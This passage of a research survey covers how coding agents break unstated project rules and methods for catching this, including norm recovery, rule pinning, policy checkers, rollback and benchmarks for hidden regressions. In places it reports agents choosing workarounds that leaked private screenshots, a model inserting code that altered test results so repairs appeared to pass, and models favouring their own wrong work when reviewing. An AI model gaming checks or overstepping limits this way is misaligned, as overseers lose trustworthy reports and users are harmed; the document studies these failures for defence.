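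Incident reports miss some of the problems that agents introduce. Al Hasan and Biswas found no incidents under their label for vulnerable dependencies, whereas Singla and colleagues found 924 package versions with known vulnerabilities in agents' pull requests. The two datasets cover different users, and a vulnerable package may never cause harm, but agents were adding such packages without anyone filing a complaint. The single copyright incident is also poor evidence that licence violations are rare. Only 11 of the 547 incidents involved legal or compliance risk, and many of those concerned offensive or biased code.

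Damage that takes a long time to notice is also likely to be missing from these reports. The library crash was obvious as soon as the new code ran, but the oversized database cost money for six months before its owner noticed. The GitHub incidents run only to January 2026, and most date from the second half of 2025, so they would not include damage that took a year to notice.

The 60% share of high and critical incidents probably has a similar explanation. People are more likely to complain publicly about lost work than about a clumsy error message, so the figure doesn't show that most failures by coding agents are severe.

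Public reports also leave out failures that companies handle internally and those that someone catches in time. One engineer told Fortune (2026) about a change that "would have taken down our database in production" if the company had released it. Near misses could show which checks work, but companies have little reason to publish them.

A systematic search can find some of what voluntary reports leave out. The manufacturer's security team had not found the billing screenshots, which were still online when Glow contacted the company. Researchers could search for other unnoticed failures similarly, for example by running a licence scanner on every merged pull request from an agent. They would also know how many changes they had examined, which can't be learned from a collection of complaints.

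## Trials of methods for finding, stating and enforcing unstated constraints

A licence scanner can detect violations only of rules that someone has written down. Many requirements in the incidents above were not in any file the agent read, or they depended on facts it couldn't see. Researchers have tested ways to recover such rules from a project's code and documents, keep them visible to the agent, and stop changes that break them.

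### Recovering norms from a repository

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, built RepoNorm, which lists a project's norms before any agent starts work. It writes each norm as n = (r, s, c, e), where r is the rule, s is its scope (the files it covers), c is the condition that makes it apply, and e is an exception, if there is one. Suppose a project's guide contains the sentence "For new tests, use pytest" (a Python testing tool). The rule is to use pytest, the scope is the tests folder, and the condition is that someone is adding a new test. Without the condition, an agent might rewrite all the old tests.

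Unwritten norms are harder to recover. One example comes from Jinja, a Python library that fills in templates for web pages. Its filters are functions that transform a value inside a template, and some must handle an empty list sensibly.

RepoNorm first uses a language model to form a hypothesis from the code. Given an empty list, the filters `first` and `random` both return a special "undefined" value, which the website's programmer can configure. The hypothesis is that every filter that reduces a list to a single value does the same.

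The system then checks this hypothesis against a defined population, here every function in the file that contains Jinja's filters. A model labels each function it inspects as support, a counterexample, ineligible or unknown. The filters `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max` support the hypothesis. But `sum` returns its starting value, normally zero, and `join` returns an empty string, so both are counterexamples.

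RepoNorm therefore narrows the rule to filters that select one element from the list, which excludes `sum` and `join`, and runs the check again. It doesn't treat `min` and `max` as independent evidence, because they share the same underlying code. It can also look for evidence in the project's history. When Jinja's developers reorganised the filters, they kept the same behaviour in a second version of `first`, which supports the rule.

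The search for counterexamples makes RepoNorm less likely to mistake a coincidence for a rule. It protects less against a mistake that programmers have repeated everywhere, because such a mistake has no counterexamples. A model also judges whether each pattern is worth following, but agents in Vechev's experiments readily copied insecure code that surrounded their work.

### The trial on 121 tasks

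He, Zhang and colleagues tested RepoNorm on 121 tasks, each of which added a feature to one of six fairly small Python projects. They compiled 160 reference norms separately from RepoNorm's output and wrote automatic checks for them. Three models attempted every task once without extra guidance and once with RepoNorm's list. The table shows the change for each model.

| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
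| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance with all norms | 65.6% → 72.6% | 63.9% → 68.7% | 57.6% → 63.4% |
| Contribution norms (tests, documentation, changelog, style) | 33.8% → 49.2% | 32.2% → 43.4% | 25.3% → 33.3% |
| Behavioural norms (compatibility, interfaces, dependencies) | 96.5% → 96.0% | 94.8% → 93.8% | 87.6% → 90.3% |
| Norms that the request did not state | 52.1% → 61.3% | 50.1% → 55.8% | 43.4% → 49.7% |
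| Functional success | 59.5% → 68.6% | 44.6% → 52.1% | 30.6% → 36.4% |
| Joint success | 3.3% → 8.3% | 2.5% → 5.0% | 0.8% → 1.7% |

In relative terms, overall compliance rose by 7% to 11%, and compliance with contribution norms rose by 32% to 45%. The gains in functional and joint success were not statistically significant. Joint success is low partly because a patch has to satisfy every norm that applies to its task, and the average task has more than eight.

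Almost all the improvement is in compliance with contribution norms. In one task without guidance, Qwen added an option to a Jinja filter and passed all 171 functional checks, but left out the changelog entry that the project's contribution guide requires. A missing entry annoys maintainers but harms few users. Behavioural norms are closer to the failures in the incident reports, but the trial found no clear effect on compliance with them, perhaps because it was already high.

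In a third condition, the agents instead received automatically generated documentation of the project. This raised functional success for two of the models but hardly changed compliance, apparently because a description of how code works does not identify which parts of it are requirements.

RepoNorm's lists were fairly accurate but far from complete. In a sample of 300 norms, 86% had every field correct, but the lists fully covered only 35 of the 160 reference norms (22%). Adding the uncertain candidates that a second model approved raised full coverage to 52.5% and lowered accuracy to 75%. He, Zhang and colleagues did not test coding agents with these longer lists.

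### Instruction files

Many projects keep their rules in a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which agents load at the start of a session. More than 60,000 open-source repositories have one, according to figures cited in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects, with and without these files. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average, and files written by a language model lowered it by 2 points. Neither change was statistically significant. The model-written files also raised costs by more than 20%.

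*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect from context files in 288 runs on 17 tasks, although a study of this size would miss even a 30-point difference more than 40% of the time. Khatri examined patches that narrowly failed and found that the agents usually had the information they needed but made a design or coding mistake.

Both studies found that instruction files help little with the visible task, but they graded the agents with functional tests, so they didn't measure whether the files prevent hidden failures. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend keeping the files for conventions and non-functional requirements that appear nowhere else.

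Agents do react to the files. In Gloaguen and colleagues' runs, agents used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. In one of Khatri's projects, the file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the suite 2.4 times per attempt with the file and 3.7 times without it.

Compliance looks worse in ordinary work. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared agents' commits (saved changes) with their projects' instruction files. Average compliance was 66.0% for Copilot, 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Compliance with instructions about testing was only 49.2%. Most of the checks were lenient, so true compliance is probably lower. The individual rates are rough because the typical instruction was checked against only three commits.

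Whether agents follow a rule also depends on what it requires. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on the rules that some open-source projects set for contributions made with AI. Without a reminder, the agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs. They sometimes followed rules that add a step, such as disclosing the use of AI, but never followed rules that required them to refuse the task or hand it over to a person. Some of these rates come from as few as nine runs. The agents that published private screenshots also chose a workaround instead of stopping.

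Rearranging the file is unlikely to solve this. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study of 1,650 Claude Code sessions in which the file's structure had no detectable effect on compliance. In SWE-Gate, many violations remain even when the agent has read the exact constraint.

### Rules lost when a session is summarised

A long session eventually contains more text than a model can handle, so the agent program replaces older messages with a summary, a process called compaction. A summary that focuses on the task may leave out a rule from the start of the session.

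*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether seven models still followed a rule after their session was summarized, using nine simulated office tasks. Each session began with a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company or not spending more than $100, and ended with a request that would break it. No model broke a rule that was still in view. After one summary, the models broke the rule in 30% of runs. They broke it in 47% of runs when they had never received it, so the summary removed nearly two thirds of the rule's benefit.

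The violations seem to be caused by the loss of the rule rather than the length of the session. One model, GLM-5.1, never broke the rule in a long session without a summary. It broke the rule in 60% of runs with a summary that omitted it, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

Summaries raised violations of rules specific to one organisation by 50 points, but raised violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing personal data, by only 6. This fits the theoretical prediction that agents break local rules more often than universal ones. A model that has learned a norm in training can still follow it when the summary leaves it out.

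Chen's remedy, called pinning, has the agent program store the rule separately and insert it word for word after every summary. The pinned rules took up about 47 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). Violations fell to zero for all seven models, and in a separate test agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. Pinning also worked when Chen hid the relevant rule among 15 others.

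The 30% rate depends on how much the program shortens the session. The violation rate was 7% when the summary was limited to 300 words and 28% when it was limited to 15. Rules in the system message, which many programs preserve, did not decay. The greatest risk for a coding agent is therefore probably a rule that it read once, for example in a contribution guide, and that the program doesn't reload.

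### Facts outside the agent's view

An agent can know a rule and still break it because it lacks a fact needed to apply it. If a company forbids sending personnel files to engineers, the agent has to know which files are personnel files and who is an engineer. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) presents PhantomPolicy, a benchmark of such cases that covers eight types of violation in office work.

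| Type | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Context boundary | Content from an internal conversation goes to an outsider |
| Text-output leakage | The user mentions confidential figures, and the agent repeats them in an outgoing message |
| Oversharing | The agent shares a whole folder that contains one restricted file |
| Audience restriction | A document goes to someone outside its permitted audience |
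| Accumulated session leakage | The agent reads a confidential file and later uses it in a summary for an outsider |
| Cross-context dataflow | A confidential document goes to the outside party it concerns |
| High-value resource protection | The agent deletes or forwards an ordinary-looking email thread that matters to a legal case |
| Temporal validity | The recipient has left, or their contract has ended |

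PhantomPolicy has 60 risky requests and 60 safe ones. The files and contact lists contain no warnings, so nothing the agent sees marks a document as restricted. Five models committed violations in 286 of 300 risky runs (95.3%). When Wu and Gong added the company's general rules to the instructions but still withheld the facts, violations fell to 40.7%. With the rules added, the rate ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. The instructions also told the agents to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions, which probably raised all these rates.

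Wu and Gong's remedy, Sentinel, runs outside the model and stores the missing facts as a graph. The graph's nodes are people, documents, projects and groups, with labels such as "internal" or "no longer active". When the agent tries to send, share or delete something, Sentinel makes the corresponding change to a temporary copy of the graph. It then checks the copy against seven rules and allows the action, blocks it or prompts the user for clarification.

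For example, a user asks an agent to read an overview written for partners and an internal financial report, then email a combined summary to Tom, who works for another company. Sentinel allows and records both reads. When the agent tries to send the email, Sentinel adds two links to its temporary graph, one from each document to Tom. The link from the overview is acceptable because partners may read the overview. The link from the financial report connects an internal document to an outsider, so Sentinel blocks the email even though each step looked harmless by itself.

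Wu and Gong compared Sentinel with a simple filter that searches visible content for suspicious words and figures. They judged both against human labels for about 600 runs. Some numbers below are totals of their published counts.

| Method | Accuracy | Violations caught | Violations missed | Safe runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content filter | 68.8% | 122 | 182 | 5 |
| Sentinel | 93.0% | 267 | 37 | 5 |

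In ten of Sentinel's 37 misses, it asked for clarification, which Wu and Gong did not count as stopping the violation.

The test favoured Sentinel, whose designers also wrote the benchmark and gave the system complete and correct facts about a small imaginary company. The filter was much simpler than commercial products. The result shows that a system with the right facts can detect these violations, but not how well it would work in a real company.

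A similar system might have prevented the screenshot leak if it had a record of which images came from private projects and which repositories were public. But Sentinel has translation rules for only a few office tools. A coding agent with a command line can publish a file in many more ways, and each would need its own rule.

### Checks before a change takes effect

Some rules can run as programs without a detailed model of the organisation. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into checks that run outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the agent had the same rules only in its instructions.

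Rules about the order of actions also suit automatic enforcement. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) with customer service agents, which had to follow rules such as confirming a customer's identity before looking up an order. Their system, Agent-C, translates each rule into a logical formula. Before the agent uses a tool, a solver checks whether that step would break the formula. If it would, the model has to choose another step. Compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, and both completed slightly more tasks.

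Agent-C reaches 100% because it is designed to block every forbidden step. The figure applies only to the rules as someone has formalised them. A project could use the same approach to require a licence scan before an agent submits any change.

For cloud systems, the natural place for a check is the infrastructure code, a set of files that describe the servers, databases and permissions a company wants. Khan, Wasif and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code*, describe MACOG, a group of agents that write such files. MACOG accepts a program T only if it satisfies this formula:

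Φ(T, C) = χ_schema(T) ∧ χ_policy(T, C) ∧ χ_deploy(T) ∧ (cost(T) ≤ B)

Each χ is a predicate, a test that is either true or false, and ∧ means "and". The program must have a valid form, comply with the policies in the constraint set C, deploy successfully in a test environment, and have an estimated cost within the budget B. A typical policy forbids publicly readable storage. When a test fails, MACOG uses the violation to choose a small edit and reruns the tests.

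The cost condition would have rejected the oversized Azure database before the agent created it if someone had set a suitable value for B.

Khan and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 74.0 out of 100 on a benchmark of infrastructure tasks with the full MACOG system and 61.5 without the agent that checks security policies. These figures need confirmation because a caption in the paper describes the column of MACOG scores containing the 74.0 as "placeholder values".

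### Undoing repairs to live systems

Agents that repair a running cloud service can't always predict what a command will do. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, propose a rule called transactional no-regression, which lets an agent try a repair but undoes it if the system ends up in a worse state. They measure the severity of a state s as

μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

where |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service guarantees, |L| the amount of lost capacity, and the weights w set the importance of each. A complete crash has infinite severity.

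The agent records the current state and runs a limited sequence of commands, at most 20 in the paper's system. It keeps the result if the service has not crashed and the severity is no higher than before. Otherwise, an undo agent restores the recorded state. The paper illustrates this with four repairs.

| Repair | Severity before, during and after | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move work off a faulty machine | 12 → 18 → 9 | Keep |
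| Upgrade the software in stages | 15 → 22 → 11 | Keep |
| Install a faulty software image | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undo, back to 15 |
| Apply one quick fix | 15 → x | Keep if x is at most 15 |

The agent keeps only changes that don't raise the severity and undoes the rest, so by induction no completed repair leaves the severity above its starting value. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undoing a change restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS therefore rejects commands it can't reverse or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. On two sets of simulated failures, it fixed at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents.

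The main weakness for cross-domain failures is the definition of severity. If an agent clears an alert by opening a database to the internet, |A| falls while |V| and |L| stay the same, so STRATUS keeps the change. A repair that multiplies the cloud bill would also pass. Like a test suite, the rule prevents regressions only in what is measured, in this case by μ. Customers may also notice the temporary rise from 12 to 18 in the first row, and an undo command cannot retrieve data that has already leaked.

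STRATUS's results come from benchmarks. Companies use other agents of this kind in production, but *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that every production report comes from the company that built the agent. One of those companies reported a 7.1% rate of errors caused by its agent after more than a year.

### Coverage and upkeep

These trials used different tasks and measures, so comparing their percentages doesn't show which method works best. The methods do differ in what they require and how they are likely to fail.

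| Method | What someone must supply | What it is likely to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RepoNorm | A repository that shows or states its norms | Norms that leave no trace in the project |
| Instruction file | Rules in plain language | Rules the agent reads but doesn't follow |
| Pinning | A rule short enough to quote | Anything nobody has stated |
| Sentinel | Current facts about people and documents | Violations that depend on a missing fact |
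| Policy predicates | A precise test for each rule | Rules without a test |
| Transactional no-regression | A severity measure and a reliable undo | Harm outside the measure |

Automatic enforcement covers only what someone has encoded. *Nidus* (2026) tests this with a system that automatically checks a project's requirements and design records before accepting a change. In the evaluation, the system rejected 32 of 49 removals, each of a single element. It accepted the removal of all five connectors because no rule required them. It also accepted the removal of all ten of its own checks because the test copy lacked the real project's protection. Pull requests that change a project's test pipeline carry a similar risk.

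Facts, like rules, go out of date. In a separate test, Sentinel initially caught every violation. Wu and Gong then deleted parts of its records at random. It caught 87% of violations on average with 90% of the records left, and 52% with 50% left. A company that uses such a system has to update its records whenever people join, leave or change roles.

An outdated instruction can be worse than none because agents may obey it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of their choices. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that matched the current code from 4.2% to 91.4%. Matching the code helps when the file is wrong, but an agent that follows code that breaks a valid rule will repeat the violation.

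RepoNorm can regenerate a list in about nine minutes, so upkeep is fairly easy for small projects. Using the lists adds more overhead than maintaining them, since agents given them used about a third more tokens and a quarter more time.

### False alarms and conflicting rules

A wrong norm can lead an agent to make an unnecessary change or avoid a good one. RepoNorm's standard lists contain about 142 norms each, so at 86% accuracy, about 20 entries per list contain an error. The longer lists average about 450 norms, of which roughly 110 would contain an error. Some of these errors are minor, because an entry counted as wrong if even one field was inaccurate.

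Sentinel raised false alarms in 5 of 295 safe runs, on a benchmark where half the runs were violations. If only 1% of everyday actions broke a rule and Sentinel's error rates stayed the same, about two thirds of its blocks would be mistaken. Asking the user to confirm each outgoing message would avoid wrong blocks, but Wu and Gong expect people to approve messages without thinking when there are many. The user also may not know which file is restricted.

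The methods handle conflicts between rules differently. RepoNorm sends a norm to review when conflicting evidence about it remains unresolved. MACOG requires all its conditions to hold at once. If its attempts run out, it reports which conditions it could not satisfy, so a person can decide whether to raise the budget or relax a policy. STRATUS uses weights to resolve conflicts, so enough cleared alerts can outweigh a broken service guarantee without anyone deciding that case.

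Sentinel applies the strictest result of any rule. Wu and Gong prove that adding a rule never makes it miss a violation it would otherwise have caught. By the same logic, each new rule can only block more actions, and two badly matched rules could block every way of doing a legitimate task. Sentinel also acts only when the agent tries to do something, so it can't catch an omission, such as failing to tell a customer about a data breach.

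### Constraints that resist formalisation

Some requirements have no precise test, such as whether an image's text description helps a blind visitor. RepoNorm and instruction files can still state these requirements in ordinary language, but the agent must judge whether it has met them. RepoNorm's own evaluation had a similar limit. Its documentation checks detected whether a patch changed the documentation, but not whether the documentation was correct, and all 39 test patches with misleading documentation passed.

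Partial formalisation may be the best option for these cases. A project can write a test that detects any change to who may read a folder and then requires a person's approval, even though it can't write a test for whether the access policy is good. People then have to judge only a small number of changes, and the check doesn't depend on the agent recognising the problem. However, someone must have foreseen that folder permissions matter, and the person who approves the change must understand it.

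## Evaluations that look for regressions the agent cannot see

A project that adopts one of these methods still has to test whether the method prevents damage that produces no signal for the agent. To do this, it has to run checks the agent can't see on the code before and after the change. Most of the benchmarks described so far test one change at a time, but in ordinary work each change builds on the last, so an unnoticed mistake stays in the code.

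### Twenty requests in a row

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measures what happens when an agent keeps building on its own code, right or wrong. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request corresponds to a real change for which the developers also wrote tests. A language model turned those tests into a written description, and the agent receives only the description. The agent handles each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous request, and isn't told that the requests form a chain.

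After each submission, a separate grader runs the hidden tests for the current request and all earlier ones, both on the code the agent received and on the code it submitted. Cuadron and Gupta call it a silent miss if the current request's tests fail, and a regression if a test that passed on the received code fails on the submitted code. The agent isn't told about either, and the next request follows regardless. A chain is complete if the final code passes every test.

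Ten models attempted each chain eight times. Agents completed 95% of requests on average when given them one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. In just under 40% of attempts, they finished the whole chain without missing a request or breaking a test along the way.

| Model | Requests completed within chains | Chains completed | Chains with a regression | Gain in completion from one outside message (points) |
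| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 66.7% | 22.9% | 7.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8% | 61.6% | 28.1% | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2% | 53.2% | 35.1% | 2.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2% | 51.5% | 40.5% | 12.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.0% | 51.2% | 30.1% | 22.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73.9% | 51.1% | 30.1% | 16.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2% | 50.3% | 37.8% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.8% | 45.2% | 42.2% | 1.1 |
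| Kimi K3 | 68.8% | 44.2% | 42.8% | 7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 39.2% | 42.4% | 6.4 |

The last column comes from a separate experiment, described below. Models with similar completion rates can have different regression rates. Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 completed almost the same share of chains, but the share in which Fable 5 broke working behaviour was 10 percentage points higher.

Agents did not get much worse as a chain went on. Most of the models had roughly a 5% chance per request of making their first mistake, and at that rate an agent would get through 20 requests without one about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). In 38.5% of these first failures, every test for the new request passed and only earlier behaviour broke, so a benchmark that ran only the new tests would have accepted the change.

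One of these regressions occurred in cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels that a programmer places above a function, and GPT-5.6 made each of them turn the function into a command. Request 9 asked for all three to work together on one function. The agent no longer remembered request 8, but it saw in the project's history that the decorators were only one commit old and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". After its rewrite, the visible application tests and the new hidden test passed, but two of the decorators no longer created a command when used alone.

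### Building on an unnoticed mistake

After a silent miss, agents failed the next request's own tests 18 percentage points more often on average than after a verified success. Part of this gap arises because difficult requests tend to follow one another. To separate that from the effect of the miss itself, Cuadron and Gupta had three models attempt the same requests starting from the developers' correct code. Fable 5 failed 13.1% of the time on correct code and 21.8% after a miss, GPT-6 Astra 13.5% and 28.5%, and Kimi K3 5.6% and 25.0%. Fable 5's difference could be due to chance, but the other two are too large to be.

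Only 27% of the tests that failed at some point in a chain ever passed again. Agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but their testing did little to prevent misses. Submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* similarly found that GPT-5.2 writes almost no new tests and still performs about as well as top-ranking agents.

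A second agent was not much help as a reviewer. Each of the ten models judged 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, and could write and run tests before deciding. Their verdicts were right 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The GPT models also accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37% to 52% of other models'.

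### What one outside message changes

Cuadron and Gupta then repeated the chains with a little feedback. Whenever one of the first 19 requests left a hidden test failing, the agent received a message saying only that verification had failed, and it had one chance to make repairs. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gains for the three GPT models are small enough to be due to chance.

The share of chains with a regression also rose for every model, by 3.2 to 8.9 percentage points. The agent made the repair in another new conversation, so it had to rediscover its earlier work before fixing it.

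Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its misses in one round when the feedback named the failing tests, compared with 16.8% after one message that didn't name them and 28.8% after four such messages. But repairs with named tests also broke something else more often (12.0% of rounds, compared with 7.2%). A checker for licences or accessibility should therefore report exactly what is wrong, and the project should rerun its other checks after the repair.

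In a smaller trial, the agent sometimes received the same message about correct work. When Opus 5.5 received this false alarm for half of its correct submissions, it got no benefit from the feedback.

BOBA-Bench's tests check only what the program does, so all the regressions it finds are functional. The benchmark therefore shows what happens when a check is missing, but not how often a fix breaks a licence condition, a speed limit or an access policy. Cuadron and Gupta note that it doesn't measure damage to untested behaviour. The projects are also small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start. A model that re-examined doubtful cases attributed 795 of 4,787 failures to tests that were stricter than the description or conflicted with it.

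### Is agents' code harder to build on?

Code that passes its tests can also be hard to change later. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested this with 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. For each task, they emptied the functions that the human fix would later change and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only the versions that passed the existing tests. The same agent then attempted the benchmark's issue twice, starting once from its own version and once from the human-written version.

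In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent did worse on its own code than on human code. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. When the agent's version handled invalid input or errors differently from the human one, for instance by returning an empty value instead of raising an error, the odds that a disagreement between the two attempts favoured the human code nearly doubled. Standard measures of code complexity did not predict when the agent would do worse.

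These changes resemble hidden failures because the rewritten functions passed every existing test but had lost a behaviour that mattered later. The link between the changes and the later failures is only partly established, since a language model traced the failure directly to the changed behaviour in about a fifth of the cases it examined.

BOBA-Bench found a much smaller difference. Its comparison covered only cases where hidden tests confirmed that the agent had gotten all the earlier requests right. In those cases, agents did about 1 point worse on average on their own code than on the developers' code. The study's newer models may fully explain the smaller difference, but success rates were also above 90% on both kinds of code, which leaves little room for a difference. Patel and colleagues' tasks were harder, so their result may still apply to difficult changes.

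### Few tests for anything except function

BOBA-Bench and SWE-bench both take their hidden tests from projects' histories, so they can't include many tests for security, speed or accessibility if developers rarely write them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7% to 8% of tests targeted non-functional requirements. Most of those tests covered security, and far fewer covered performance, memory use or recovery from faults.

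The figure describes tests for applications built around language models, not tests for the code that coding agents write, and the share may differ in ordinary projects. Other studies of agent projects found related gaps. Dai, Openja and Shin (2026) examined 157 agent projects in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* and found that quality checks concentrate on basic functions and on restricting high-risk actions. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) found that existing tests have limited ability to detect bugs in the code that handles a model's output.

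Huo and colleagues give practical reasons for the shortage of tests. A speed test needs a realistic workload, a security test needs hostile input, and a recovery test needs a way to make other services fail on purpose. Anyone building a cross-domain evaluation will have to write most of these tests, because project histories won't contain them.

### Design choices for a cross-domain evaluation

No benchmark described so far covers all five domains (security, licences and project rules, performance, accessibility, and cost and operations). One that did could give the agent checkers for three domains and hide the checkers for the other two. There are ten ways to choose the hidden pair, and each domain is hidden in four of them. Running all ten gives two violation rates per domain, one with a visible checker and one without, and the difference is the benefit of the checker. Additional runs with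 no checkers would test the theoretical prediction that a new check can push violations into domains that remain unchecked.

Some domains should stay permanently hidden, and preferably unannounced. If an agent improves on the five known domains but not on, say, rules about how long a company may keep personal data, it has learned specific checks rather than a general habit of looking for requirements.

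The grader should compare each constraint before and after the change, as BOBA-Bench does for functional tests. If a page has 40 elements with poor contrast and an agent's fix leaves it with 41, testing only the final page would count all 41 against the agent. The grader also has to match individual violations, because if it compared only totals, an agent that repaired three elements and damaged three others would appear to have changed nothing.

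An evaluation should score function and each constraint domain separately as well as jointly. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) explains that a security score is not enough because an attempt that implements nothing passes every security test. A joint score alone isn't enough either, because a team can't use it to decide whether to buy a licence scanner or hire an accessibility tester.

The evaluation also needs tasks to which no constraint applies. Without them, an agent that refuses unusual requests or adds needless safeguards would look better than it is. These tasks also lower the violation rate if they are counted in it. If an agent breaks a licence condition in 5 of 50 tasks that involve outside code, and the evaluation includes 150 tasks that don't, the violation rate is 10% of relevant tasks but 2.5% of all tasks. A maintainer needs the 10% rate to decide how closely to review patches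 that copy code, and the 2.5% rate to estimate next month's total violations. That estimate is reliable only if the evaluation's mix of tasks resembles real work. SWE-Gate's rates cover only relevant tasks.

Severity complicates comparisons between agents. Suppose agent A forgets a changelog entry in 30 of 200 runs, while agent B forgets it in 10 and exposes a password in 2. B has fewer violations but does more harm if one exposed password is worse than ten missing changelog entries. A weighted score would reflect this, but it would depend mostly on the rarest events. If a password counts as 100 changelog entries, one fewer exposure would cut B's score from 210 to 110. It is therefore better to publish the counts for each severity level next to the weighted total, so that readers can apply their own weights.

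### Four ways to decide whether a change did damage

| Method | Suited to | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executable checker | Constraints with a precise test | Rejects good solutions its author did not foresee; misses everything else |
| Differential testing | Changes in behaviour that nobody thought to specify | Also flags the intended change |
| Human review | Requirements that need judgement | Slow, expensive and inconsistent |
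| Model judge | Many patches and constraints written in plain language | Errors that are hard to see and may favour the judge's own model |

Executable checkers are cheap to run. Cuadron and Gupta estimate that the computing for one hidden check costs about a tenth of a cent. Most of the cost is in writing the checkers, and mistakes are common even with careful review. BOBA-Bench dropped 14 chains after the evaluation because a hidden test relied on earlier code working exactly as the developers had written it.

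The checker also has to run where no agent can alter it. While building BOBA-Bench, Cuadron and Gupta had a model repair broken test environments, and an automatic checker decided whether each repair worked. Some of the repaired environments contained code that changed a passing test result to a failing one so that the environment would appear to meet the requirements. The checker had been running inside the environment it was judging. They discarded 32 environments and moved the checker into a separate container.

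Differential testing runs the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. It is the best of the four at finding requirements that nobody wrote down, because nobody has to specify the right answer in advance. *Merged, Not Measured* found undisclosed changes in performance fixes this way. For a bug fix, someone must then separate the intended differences from the unintended ones, perhaps by excluding inputs that triggered the original bug.

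A before-and-after comparison detects a regression only if it measures the property that broke. Comparing single runs of Debian's random number generator from before and after the 2006 patch would not have revealed the damage, which showed only across many runs.

A more limited comparison checks only for crashes and hangs, which are faults whatever the correct output is. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Code rewrite ten standard Linux programs from their manuals, then fed random input to both the new and the human-written versions. The agent's versions were typically at least as reliable, with fewer memory errors, but were more likely to hang. Because the test ignores what the programs output, differences in wording don't affect the result, but the test would also miss a program that gives a wrong answer without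 crashing or hanging.

People and model judges both make mistakes, and an evaluation can correct for these if it knows how often they occur. One way is to mix in patches whose status is already known, much as METR had maintainers judge human patches that their projects had already merged. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of known violations, wrongly flag 5% of clean patches, and flag 12% of an agent's patches. The estimated true rate is

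(0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 9.3%

The correction divides by the difference between the two rates, so it is less reliable when that difference is small. For the ten model reviewers in BOBA-Bench, the average difference was only about 0.04, so an error of one percentage point in the share of flagged patches would move the estimate by about 25 points. Those models had to judge whether a whole implementation was correct. Yu and colleagues gave their model judges one specific constraint at a time, and the judges agreed with human experts in about four cases out of five. A model judge is therefore more useful with a narrow question. It should also come from a different company than the agent it judges.

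### How many runs it takes

Serious violations may be rare, and a small evaluation will often miss them. If an agent has a probability p of breaking a constraint in each independent run, the chance of seeing at least one violation in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 2%, this reaches 95% only at n = 149:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) = 148.3

An agent that commits no violations in 100 runs could still have a violation rate of nearly 3%. A true rate of 2.95% would produce no violations in 100 runs 5% of the time, so the 95% upper limit is close to 3%. The limit after n runs without a violation is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 such runs.

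| Goal | Runs needed |
| --- | --- |
| See a 2% violation at least once, with 95% probability | 149 |
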